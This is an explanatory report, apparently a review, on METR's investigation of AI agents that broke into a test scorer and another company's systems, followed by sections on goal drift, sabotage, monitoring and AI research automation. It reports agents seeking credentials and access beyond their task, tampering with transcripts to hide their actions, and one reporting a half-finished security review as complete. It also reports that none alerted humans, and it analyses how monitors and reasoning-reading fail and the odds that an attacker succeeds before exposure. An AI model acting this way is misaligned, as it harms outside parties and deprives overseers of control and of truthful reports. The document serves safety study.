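The board made up for several of the limits that had stopped earlier agents. It kept information that would otherwise have disappeared when a run ended. The agent that started the board was running low on budget when a second agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left, so the first agent handed over its notes. The second agent divided the work into projects and gave out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

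Errors also did less harm to the group than they would have done to a single agent. Agents that had little budget left, or expected to fail anyway, volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs. Several crashed, but the others learned from the result. The agents also agreed on ways to claim a job, object to a plan and prove who had sent a message.

The agents often worked together poorly. They overwrote one another's work and made confident predictions that turned out wrong. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but it could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the group had not found a general way past the scorer.

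### What the agents seemed to want

Most of the attackers seemed to want a passing score. METR had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason each. By this count, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of other agents' runs, 66 showed a broader interest in shared systems or login details, and 21 showed an interest in helping other agents. METR did not check these labels in detail.

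Even the modest goal of passing a test gave the agents a reason to seek wider access, share it and hide what they had done. Agents can be dangerous in this way without seeking power for its own sake.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this seldom stopped them. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and a third dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset after a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. But no agent alerted a human, and METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

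These findings have limits. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

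The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar escapes reported by Anthropic and dozens of other incidents that METR recorded across the major AI companies.

### Harm from agents that fail

The Hugging Face attack began with agents that were failing. In 2023, an agent with an impossible task would probably have run the same broken script until somebody stopped it, wasting money but harming nobody. A persistent agent tries something else, and once it runs out of permitted options, only those it was told to avoid are left. Some failures have therefore become more dangerous because agents are less likely to loop or give up.

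Agents can also do damage without deliberately breaking any rule. On 4 July, days before the attack, agents sent so much traffic to OpenAI's software-installation system that it stopped working. In the Vending-Bench simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to the FBI about a crime that had not happened, and with a real email account the message would have gone out. The damage is harder to notice when an agent skips half the files in a security review and reports it as complete, which leaves its user exposed to any flaws in those files.

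How much harm a failing agent can do depends mainly on what it can access. Better models fail less often, but people also trust them with more access, so each failure can do more harm.

### Goal drift and lost instructions

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal or limits it was given. This can be a memory problem, where the agent no longer has the instruction, but it can also happen when the agent stops acting on an instruction it still has.

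The Hugging Face agents remembered their limits. They had been told to use only the intended weakness, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways round it, so repeating it in every prompt would probably have changed little. They also received requests and assignments from one another on the board. METR thinks they may have treated these as orders, and an OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained them to cooperate in some situations. The agents using the board moved from asking for help to attacking another company over about three days, but those that found it during the attack joined in very quickly.

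Compaction can cause the other kind of drift. Suppose that early in a long run, a user tells an agent never to change a live database. The rule has no bearing on most of the work, so a model summarising the run to help with the next step may leave it out. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that it survives 20 summaries is 36%. The agent gets no error message when the rule disappears and carries on without it.

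A harness can prevent this by keeping safety rules in the standing instructions, which it never summarises. AutoGPT already treated its goals this way. But a limit the user adds halfway through a run normally goes into the history, where compaction can remove it. Permissions are safer still, because an agent without write access to the database cannot change it, whatever its prompt contains.

There is little research on how often either kind of drift happens. When Chen and colleagues first sorted 1,419 papers on long tasks, only ten belonged in the category for theories of failure, reliability and the oversight of long-running agents, so they had to search specifically for more. The web agents that failed to return to an interrupted task offer only a rough comparison, because a user would soon notice the wrong hotel search results but might not notice a missing safety rule until the agent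 broke it.

### Sabotage and monitoring

Sabotage would mean an agent secretly damaging the work it was given, such as by weakening a safety test or hiding a flaw in a new model. Early agents could hardly have done this, since they had trouble doing the work properly. Their lack of memory was a particular obstacle, because an agent whose sessions start blank can pursue a hidden aim for months only if each new session arrives at the same aim or finds notes about it, and people may read the notes.

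Both obstacles are weaker now. The Hugging Face agents kept shared notes for days in a place where OpenAI's staff did not expect messages. Agents also have more opportunity. OpenAI's researchers use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Kahn, so people can check only a small part of what the agents do.

Some of the July agents showed an interest in hiding their actions, mostly from software. At least 20% of those METR examined showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in making a transcript display something other than what had happened. All the cases METR found were small tests aimed at the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, such as harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious changes, though more skilful concealment would have been harder to find.

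Agents that review other agents may miss such things even without bad intent. One of METR's analysis agents described a deceptive change without making clear that it was deceptive. Another, asked to look again, suggested that the attacker might have thought it had permission. METR found no evidence that either agent was lying, but the effect on a reader was nearly the same as if they had been.

Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the main ways to catch misbehaviour. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that this method was becoming less reliable. Newer models can control what they write in their reasoning, and can do some multi-step tasks without writing any reasoning at all.

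### Is a 50% success rate good enough for an attacker?

An agent's time horizon is usually the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. That rate seems far too low for work where one mistake exposes the agent. By this argument, a horizon of a working week is a poor measure of danger, and the much shorter horizon at 99% reliability matters more.

The usual answer is that attempts take few resources and agents can make many at once. Which side is right depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and exposes the agent with probability *d*. Otherwise it fails unnoticed, and the agent can try again. The agent's chance of succeeding before anyone catches it is then *s*/(*s* + *d*).

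| Success per attempt | Exposure per attempt | Success before exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% |
| 5% | 45% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% |

An agent that succeeds one time in twenty is much more dangerous than one that succeeds half the time if the first can fail unnoticed and keep trying, while every failure by the second alerts defenders. Detection matters as much as ability, and defenders have more control over detection.

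Repeated attempts help less when they all face the same obstacle. In METR's data, models usually passed every run on a task or failed every run. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time against one target in ten and never against the rest, so its average success rate is 5%. Ten attempts on one randomly chosen target give it about a 10% chance of success, while one attempt on each of ten randomly chosen targets gives it about a 40% chance of at least one success. Being able to make many attempts therefore helps an attacker who will accept any victim more than it helps one who needs to get into a particular system.

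Exposure also has to lead to an effective response. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused several evaluations, worked on the weakness the agents had used and replaced the affected system, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon a new set of agents was using the replacement to communicate.

The objection is strongest for sabotage. An agent inside a company depends on that company's trust, and if staff caught it sabotaging work even once, they could withdraw the model and search everything it had done. Even then, the agent could escape serious consequences if people mistook its sabotage for an ordinary error, since agents make many of them.

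### Can agents do AI research without people?

If agents could improve AI models by themselves, each model could help build a better successor, and models might improve faster than people could check them. Agents now run long experiments and repair broken code well, but their weak judgement about which questions and results matter still holds them back.

METR has assessed a series of Anthropic's Mythos models for this ability. A web summary titled *METR* describes its test of Mythos Preview, which rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, test and build what Mythos Preview did. But the model judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

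In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were too easy to show its limit. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

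The later assessments relied more on information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with a few tests of its own over ten working days. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better at tasks with checkable answers than Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic did not pay for either evaluation, but it could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text.

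In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen reaches the same answer with InnovationEval, a new Epoch AI test, though he describes the evidence as early.

Agents can speed up research long before they can fully automate it. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. The estimate of the overall speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October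 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People who accept these findings still disagree about what they mean for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic concluded that they had not, and decided the same about Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the decision about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

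Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. But he also wrote that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until companies agree on shared safety standards.
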